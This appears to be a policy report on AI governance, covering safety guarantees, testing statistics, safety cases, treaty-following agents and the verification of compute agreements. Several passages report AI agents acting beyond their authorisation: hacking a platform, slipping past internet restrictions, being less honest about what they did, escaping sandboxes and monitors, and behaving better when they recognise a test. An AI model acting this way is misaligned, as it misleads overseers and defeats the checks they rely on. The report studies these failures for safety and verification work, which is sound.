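| Steps the sender is taking, and any it requests | Avoid working at cross-purposes | Commits the sender to action that others can check |
| Degree of confidence, a contact, and the time of the next update | Decide whether to wait before responding | A missed update will look suspicious |

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese electricity grid. The Chinese government sees an attack from American servers. It would welcome a message that this was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

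The technical signs are what could make the notice believable. With invented numbers, say that Chinese officials at first think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect a bare denial in 90 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of attacks. After receiving one, they should put the chance of an attack at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47 per cent,

which is almost where they started. Now suppose the notice includes details that let Chinese engineers shut the agent out. An honest government might supply these in 80 per cent of accidents, but an attacker would do so in perhaps 10 per cent of attacks, because it would be ruining its own operation. The chance of an attack then falls to

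0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent.

The details that are most damaging for the sender to reveal are therefore the ones that most calm the recipient. Intelligence agencies will want to remove them, so the two governments should agree in advance which ones they will share. American officials would also need the facts quickly, so companies must have a duty, or at least a strong incentive, to report a loss of control within hours.

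How states use a hotline matters as much as its format. Operators test the Moscow–Washington link every hour, so silence on the line is a sign of trouble. Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

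## How far can anyone guarantee what an AI system will do?

A government may break a promise about AI that it meant to keep, because it relies on systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Developers can support a claim about a system with a mathematical proof, statistics from testing, a structured argument known as a safety case, or a promise about how they will build and supervise it. These range from proofs, which give the most certainty but cover the least, to promises about procedure, which can cover almost anything but give little indication of what the system will do.

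| Guarantee | What it claims | What has to be true | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The system will stay within a stated limit, always or with at least a stated probability | The mathematical model of the system's surroundings is accurate, and the limit captures what people care about | Every step of the proof, and the assumptions it starts from |
| Statistical bound | The system fails less often than a stated rate | The tests are independent and resemble real use, and the system behaves the same way in both | The test records, or the results of repeating the tests |
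| Safety case | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The argument covers every serious danger and rests on sound evidence | The reasoning, and whatever evidence the developer discloses |
| Promise about process | The developer will take certain steps | The steps reduce the danger, and staff follow them under pressure | Records of whether staff took the steps |

### Guaranteed safe AI

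Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to give numerical safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
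- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

A verifier can block any action the AI proposes unless the action is provably safe, so this approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's inner workings.

Take an AI that controls the inflow to a town's water tank and tries to keep pumping costs low. The water level must stay between 2 and 8 metres. Let x be the present level, u the inflow over the next minute and w the town's demand over that minute, all in metres of water. Then

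next level = x + u − w.

Suppose the pump can supply anything from 0 to 1, and demand always lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The equation and these ranges make up the world model, and the limits of 2 and 8 metres are the specification. The tank will not run too low, even at the highest demand, if x + u − 0.6 ≥ 2. It will not overfill, even at the lowest demand, if x + u − 0.2 ≤ 8. The verifier therefore accepts only an inflow that satisfies

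2.6 − x ≤ u ≤ 8.2 − x,

and replaces any other choice with the nearest acceptable one. At 2 metres the pump can choose any inflow from 0.6 to 1, and at 8 metres any inflow from 0 to 0.2. Every level in between also leaves it at least one acceptable choice. A tank that starts within the limits will therefore stay within them, however strange the AI's proposals are, and an outsider can confirm this by hand without seeing the AI's code.

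The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If firefighters draw 1.5 metres in one minute while the tank stands at 2 metres, the level falls to 1.5 metres even at maximum inflow, although every line of the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per minute, this lower bound is only 59 per cent over a year of 525,600 minutes. A 99 per cent guarantee for the year would require a model that goes wrong about once a century. The proposal therefore includes monitors that check whether the model still fits, and a simpler backup controller that can take over.

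Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough. At level 8, the verifier has covered a known share of the possible situations. Level 9 adds a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a proof-checking program may need only a few hundred lines of code. This could make proofs useful between rival governments, since each could run its own checker. They would still have to agree on the world model and establish that the proof applies to the system in use.

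### Why "does no harm" resists specification

Safety in the water tank depends on one number, but a guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder to write down. Advice to leave a job may help one person and harm another, depending on their savings, their health and the local labour market. A world model would have to predict how the advice would affect each person who uses the chatbot.

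Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. They would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult. People also disagree about borderline cases, so even a perfect reading of the chatbot's beliefs would not settle what counts as harm.

Another option is to measure something simpler that usually goes along with harm, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system that aims to minimise complaints may find it easiest to discourage people from complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. More capable systems need more accurate specifications.

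International rules are also hard to define precisely. "Do not damage critical infrastructure" leaves open whether a hospital's payroll server counts, and whether slowing a network down damages it. Narrower properties are more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop working after a set time. Negotiators could define these precisely, though most of them constrain the equipment around an AI system rather than its judgement.

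### Critics of formal guarantees

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it. Developers would still have to convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term protection against major AI threats.

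*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a contributor to the original proposal, treats these as the two most substantive criticisms. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection about world models in three ways. A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. An AI that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

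The last answer is the most convincing, because a regulator or a rival can challenge an assumption only if someone has written it down. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work and an AI needs to find only one. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing the ways people might behave and requiring safety in every case. But the longer that list becomes, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

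*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that once cases become complex enough, no finite verifier can recognise every system that complies with a rule, however much computing power it has. Guarantees are still possible, because a verifier that rejects some safe actions can be right about all those it approves. For the water tank, an unnecessary rejection wastes a little electricity, but a general assistant that had to refuse most harmless requests would be hard to sell.

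### What has been built by 2026

Formal proof has worked well for small, well-defined software. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites an American military research programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the work needed to prove such software correct has grown steeply with its size.

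Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to go much further with a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. In early 2024, it aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

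By May 2026, Ammann, by then the programme's director, thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, and frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building proof tools. It also dropped a planned round of funding for AI in physical systems such as energy grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA adds that events had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

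AI agents are now meant to write software along with proofs that a small, trusted program can check. The guarantee therefore covers the software an AI produces, whereas the gatekeeper was meant to restrain the AI itself. Verified software would help protect a power grid from any attacker, including a rival's AI agents, without an agreement between governments, but it would not help a government predict how those agents will behave. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its most ambitious tools are still under development.

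### The arithmetic of testing

Where nobody can prove a claim, developers can test it. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the same test less than one time in twenty. Establishing a limit of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

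People can easily infer too much from a clean record. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below about one failure in 333,000 miles.

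Three million trials are feasible for some software. If each takes an hour, 10,000 copies running in parallel could finish in 12.5 days. But the trials have to be independent. If testers repeat 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the system always responds to a given scenario the same way, they have run only 3,000 informative trials. Testing for rare crises is harder. Saltini and Pan suggest a threshold for accidental nuclear launch of one in ten million per year, which would take 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch to establish this way. Simulations could shorten the time, but the result would then depend on how closely they resemble a real crisis.

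### When real use differs from the test

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. The old safety record would then be a worse guide to future accidents. AI changes the conditions in which people use it, so developers should expect earlier test results to become less reliable.

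Hostile users are a bigger problem because they look for failures. If one prompt in a million defeats a safeguard, an ordinary user is unlikely ever to type it. But an attacker who tries three million prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

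Test results are the weakest guide to how a model will behave in real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the first as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The figure for humans was 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Newer models may well do better.

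There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of such actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they also found that models misbehaved less when they were aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

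Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300,000 of three million clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no upper limit.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how well tests predicted behaviour. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

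In August the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. In September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. The interview also described the model continuing tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testing found these faults before release, but the newer model did worse than the older one, so a guarantee for one version cannot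 simply carry over to the next.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment means training a model to act as people intend. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments they run in.

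At present, OpenAI can promise mostly containment and a quick response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fast agent could do a lot in that hour. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives competitors some reason to do without it.

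These reports concern one company and do not show that its systems are worse than its competitors', because a company that monitors its agents less will discover fewer incidents.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

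Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent will not attack anyone over the internet during training. The developer might argue that a sandbox keeps the agent offline, and that a monitor will stop it if it gets out. If each safeguard goes through 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer could claim that each fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. If the failures are independent, both fail together less than once in a million trials, which would have taken three million trials to show directly.

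If a sandbox and a monitor each fail one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. But an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitor. If it evades the monitor in half of its escapes, both fail one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. A written safety case at least lets critics see where the argument relies on independence.

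On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model during reinforcement learning, but not its later deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.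 Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also call for another member of staff to look for holes in the case and write a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training should pause automatically. Auditors should have enough access to check that the case is valid, and the company should publish its findings after a serious incident.

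The dissent report is a good idea, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. But the leaders with a veto work for the company and have a stake in its success, so an independent regulator with the same veto would give outsiders more assurance. The guidelines as summarised set no maximum probability of harm, so two reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it is good enough. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them.

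### Promises about process

The weakest guarantee is a developer's promise to take certain steps, such as testing for dangerous abilities or pausing when a model reaches a threshold. By March 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An outsider with access to a company's records can check whether it ran its tests on time, but the company can take every promised step and still release a dangerous system if the tests miss the danger.

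Even the trigger for such a promise can be hard to check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross an agreed capability threshold. The threshold would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published scores for its own models, but nobody outside the company can verify them because they came from its internal code.

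An advantage of process promises is that a government can make them today, even for systems that nobody knows how to prove safe, and can keep them by taking steps within its power.

### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a guarantee for agreements between states. Governments would build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The idea extends work on law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* as a plausibly desirable form of AI technology.

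*Law-Following AI 3* points out that a state can act only through its agents, and that others will hesitate to sign an agreement with a state that cannot show its agents will carry it out. This becomes more important as AI agents take over work in intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. A treaty might forbid them to attack certain infrastructure, support a coup or exchange messages in hidden codes. If the agents reliably refused to do these things, rivals would have less need to monitor every order. In terms of the assurance game, a state would think its rival more likely to hold back.

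To follow a treaty, an agent would have to understand both the treaty and the situation. A rule against attacking civilian power stations is of little use if the agent cannot tell what a server controls, or if the officer giving the order lies about it. Agents built by two countries might also interpret the same clause differently. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or that states could set up a special body to settle disputes.

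The agent would also have to refuse its own government. In ordinary safety work the developer wants the safeguard to hold, but a state tempted to break a treaty wants it to fail. Suppose an agent refuses 99.9 per cent of forbidden orders. If the state gives the order to 1,000 copies, and each responds independently, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The state could also retrain the agent to drop the restriction. Its rival would therefore need evidence that the agents in use are the ones it examined, and that no other agents or people are doing the forbidden work. The proposal covers agents that states deploy but not private ones, so a government could hand the forbidden work to a contractor. However, the proposal favours treating an agent's actions as the state's own in law, so a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

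Current systems do not meet these conditions. Scale AI, an American company, has marketed a model called Defense Llama as trained on data that includes the norms of humanitarian law, but a model trained on rules may still break them. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, and a treaty-following agent would have to stay within its limits even while its user tried to push it past them.

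A narrower guarantee looks more achievable. Engineers could put the treaty's limit outside the AI, as with the water tank, so that a simple verifier blocks any command addressed to a protected network. The agent's judgement would then matter much less. But the verifier would need a list of protected networks, and that list would show each state's rival which systems the state most fears losing.

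## Can one state check another's claims without learning its secrets?

When a state shows that it is keeping a rule, it usually reveals other things to its rival too. This is an old problem, and governments have given up agreements to avoid such disclosures. A list of protected networks, for example, could also serve as a list of targets.

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while the Americans asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a scientific calculation, and every extra visit would have given inspectors another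 chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

Better science would not have settled the matter. A state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of the ban assumed the geology most favorable to cheating. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to prepare the cavity and how much a state would lose if it were caught.

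### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to a deliberately demanding case. In it, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set amount of compute without declaring it in advance and letting the other monitor it. Neither has to slow down, because the purpose is only to give warning. Monitors might want to know how many chips each side has, how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. That information would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

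Daley's main claim is that gains in assurance can worsen this exposure. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the monitoring records. Even a series of reports containing only the word "complied" may reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, and a rival can store the records until it has better tools to analyse them. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

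This could happen, but Daley gives no case in which better monitoring ruined an agreement. During the Cold War, monitoring improved greatly after 1963, and by 1987 both governments were accepting intrusive missile inspections. The cycle he describes also depends on how much data the monitors receive. A monitor who gets one yes-or-no answer a month learns at most 12 bits a year from the answers, whereas a log of network traffic contains billions.

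Daley proposes "filterability", a design that separates the answer about compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what information left the building. He considers this unproven for frontier AI against a determined state, but engineers have proposed several ways to do it.

### A declared training run, step by step

Many of these proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a scheme that relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today, keep the file secret, and later prove that the file hasn't changed.

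The scheme works as follows:

1. Governments count the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Monitors would follow each chip from the plant to its buyer and record the owner in a directory.
2. During training, each chip pauses at random moments, computes a hash of the part of the model in its memory, and signs the hash with a secret key. The hash serves as a fingerprint of the model at that moment. Because the timing is random, the operator cannot prepare for it.
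3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They check serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
5. The developer brings the transcript to a neutral facility, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The facility confirms that the transcript matches the hashes. It then picks segments at random, starts from the saved model at the beginning of each, and repeats the training to the end of the segment.
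6. The facility compares its result with the developer's saved copy. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so it accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets of model parameters is below an agreed tolerance.
7. A program in the facility checks whether the run kept to the rule, for example by adding up its compute, and releases only the answer.
8. Intelligence agencies and others look for chips that are missing from the directory.

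The signed fingerprint in the second step is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip or program about what it is running or has run. Anyone with the chip's public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, because a state has unlimited physical access to its own chips and may be able to make one sign a false statement. Inspectors therefore also have to look for tampering.

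### How many checks are enough

Suppose a developer trains a model on forbidden data in v segments of a run, and the neutral facility gives each segment a 1 per cent chance of selection. The facility misses all v segments with probability 0.99^v, so

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^v.

If the violation covers 300 segments, the chance of catching it is about 95 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent for 69 segments and to less than 10 per cent for ten. The facility can therefore catch a large violation with about a hundredth of the original computation, but a small one will probably go undetected.

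This assumes that a re-run always exposes a bad segment. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the 300-segment violation drops to 78 per cent. Hardware noise will also cause false alarms. In a run of 100,000 segments, the facility would repeat about 1,000. If noise makes one honest segment in 1,000 fail the comparison, an honest developer has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but make cheating harder to detect. States would need to agree in advance on how to check a mismatch before treating it as a breach, for example with a second re-run on different hardware.

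Shavit also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. He assumes a world with 10 million AI chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each performing 3 × 10^15 operations a second. A 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 1,300 of them. Each would have about a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one fingerprint in that time, so a randomly chosen chip has roughly a 1-in-8,000 chance of exposing the run. For a 90 per cent chance of finding such a chip, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job takes 232 people, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

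The number of inspections needed would double if the world had twice as many chips, but detecting a run ten times larger would take only about a tenth as many. The method therefore works best for the largest runs. Fingerprints from before a run crosses the limit can't prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least double the limit. Inspectors could compensate by setting their own threshold lower.

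### What re-running misses

A short violation can matter as much as a long one. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Inspectors could re-run all the final segments of a declared run, but a developer could copy the model and fine-tune it on other chips. The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time, so a fixed threshold covers less and less.

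Forged transcripts are a deeper problem. Researchers have published ways to fool the original method of re-running segments, and Shavit left open whether anyone can find an efficient method that is provably hard to fool. A state might use more compute on a forgery than it used on the real run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, still lists detecting faked code and data among the unsolved problems. However, developers must hand over their hashes before they know which tests they will face, which gives inspectors an advantage.

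Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to distinguish AI training on a chip from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He would therefore exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that a state submits to logging.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the checks on a data centre's cables instead. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves. The operator stores the data and the inspectors store the hashes. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a protected facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. Passive optical splitters let the operator see everything that reaches the inspectors. This would partly provide Daley's filterability, and neither side would have to trust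 a processor the other had built.

In this design, if 0.1 per cent of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it, however much traffic the data centre handles. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1 per cent corresponds to 100 chips, and by Shavit's figures, 82 NVIDIA H100s could train PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, in a year. The device aims to prevent the operator from sending the results of hidden computing out through the monitored cables. It would not stop the computing itself, and inspectors would still have to watch the building for other ways out. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

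### Finding chips that nobody declared

None of these checks covers a secret data centre. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, shows how a similar gap weakened nuclear inspections. For decades IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led governments to give the agency stronger powers. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems, but those systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

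Large AI data centres use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect, but it is harder to tell what they are doing. Ansari reports that when operators cooperate, programs can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise their work. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, most alarms could be false. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 sites, ten of which hide AI training, and the program classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the sites hiding training and about 50 of the others, so only about one alarm in six would be right, which is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation.

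More precise sensors may help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements of the current that an NVIDIA H200 chip draws, and cites recordings in which training is hidden inside a declared service to users. These test-bench measurements are far from a working system in a data centre with thousands of chips.

People may be a better source of information than sensors. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical (security features inside chips, network taps and physical sensors), and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They propose making the layers largely independent, so that a state that evaded one could still be caught by another.

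The formula for segments also applies to people. If 300 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 95 per cent. But people's decisions are not independent, because a government can frighten all its staff at once or tell each of them very little. No senior scientist defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Whistleblowers are a useful addition to other checks, and states could protect and reward them without waiting for new technology.

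### Compute limits and rules of behaviour

A compute limit restricts how much processing a developer uses, which only weakly predicts what the resulting model will do. Suppose two states instead promise that their AI agents will not attack electricity grids, and each wants evidence that the other will comply before anything goes wrong. They could start by testing each other's models in a neutral facility. But each state would also need proof that the tested model is the one in use, and some information about what people ask it to do, because an agent that can repair a grid can often damage one.

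Testing could protect both sides' secrets if the facility ran one state's test questions on the other's model and released only the score. The score could still be unreliable, because some models recognise when they are being tested and behave better.

Attestation could help prove which model is running. A chip would compute a hash of the model when loading it and sign the result. Inspectors would then compare the signed hash with the hash of the tested version. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so each update would need a new test, or the states would have to agree on which updates are harmless. The hash would also need to cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model, since these can change its behaviour as much as training does.

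*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial method that addresses part of this problem. A company that fine-tunes and runs its own secret model for a customer divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values that pass between them, and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer can later choose any block and have a secure area of a processor repeat its calculation. This could show that an answer came from the promised model, but only for work the company recorded. That limit is a bigger problem for a rival state, which would worry most about unrecorded requests, than for a customer, which mainly wants to know about its own.

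The most sensitive requirement is seeing how the system is used. Under Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator would store all monitored traffic for as long as the agreement required. For a chatbot, this would include users' conversations, and for a military system it could include orders and intelligence. Even if no foreign official ever read the stored traffic, one security failure could expose far more than a record of compute would.

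According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state would have to tamper with a large number of chips to break a rule on training, but a few could be enough to break a rule on fine-tuning or use, and one might be enough to extract a powerful model. The paper suggests that inspectors thoroughly test one new device in every 1,000. They would then have a 63 per cent chance of detecting the tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if five were.

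| | Limit on training compute | Rule about a system's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors need to establish | How much compute each large run used, and that no large run is missing | How the system responds, which version is running, and what people ask it to do |
| How long they have to watch | During training | As long as anyone uses the system |
| Chips a cheat would need | Usually thousands | Perhaps one or a few |
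| Secrets at risk | The scale and timing of a country's AI work | The model's weaknesses, users' requests and military plans |

Rules about visible conduct, such as how autonomous ships act near other vessels, are much easier to check, though states learn of a breach only afterwards. To verify a compute limit, inspectors have to search a whole country for undeclared chips. Still, norms require less intrusion than arms control mainly when they cover visible conduct or when nobody tries to verify them. Proving in advance how a hidden AI system behaves would probably require more access than verifying a compute limit.

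### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

One proposal would use the same device to check both compute and behaviour. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests sealing each AI chip, or several together, in an enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would encrypt and authenticate the data leaving the enclosure, and could sign statements about what the AI chip had done. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

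*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the processor issues a signed certificate that a guarantee has been met and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. A certificate might state that a chip took no part in any training run above an agreed size, without revealing what it did instead. The processor could also enforce a rule by refusing forbidden work. Many governments would object to this if another state controlled the rules, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a few producers the power to switch those chips off.

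Rival states, such as the US and China, would also have to trust the device itself, and each might suspect a backdoor in the other's design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers several answers. Engineers from both sides could design the device together and justify every choice. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Or each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that both would want to make them hard to open. Using two sets of components would raise security costs, in the paper's example from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

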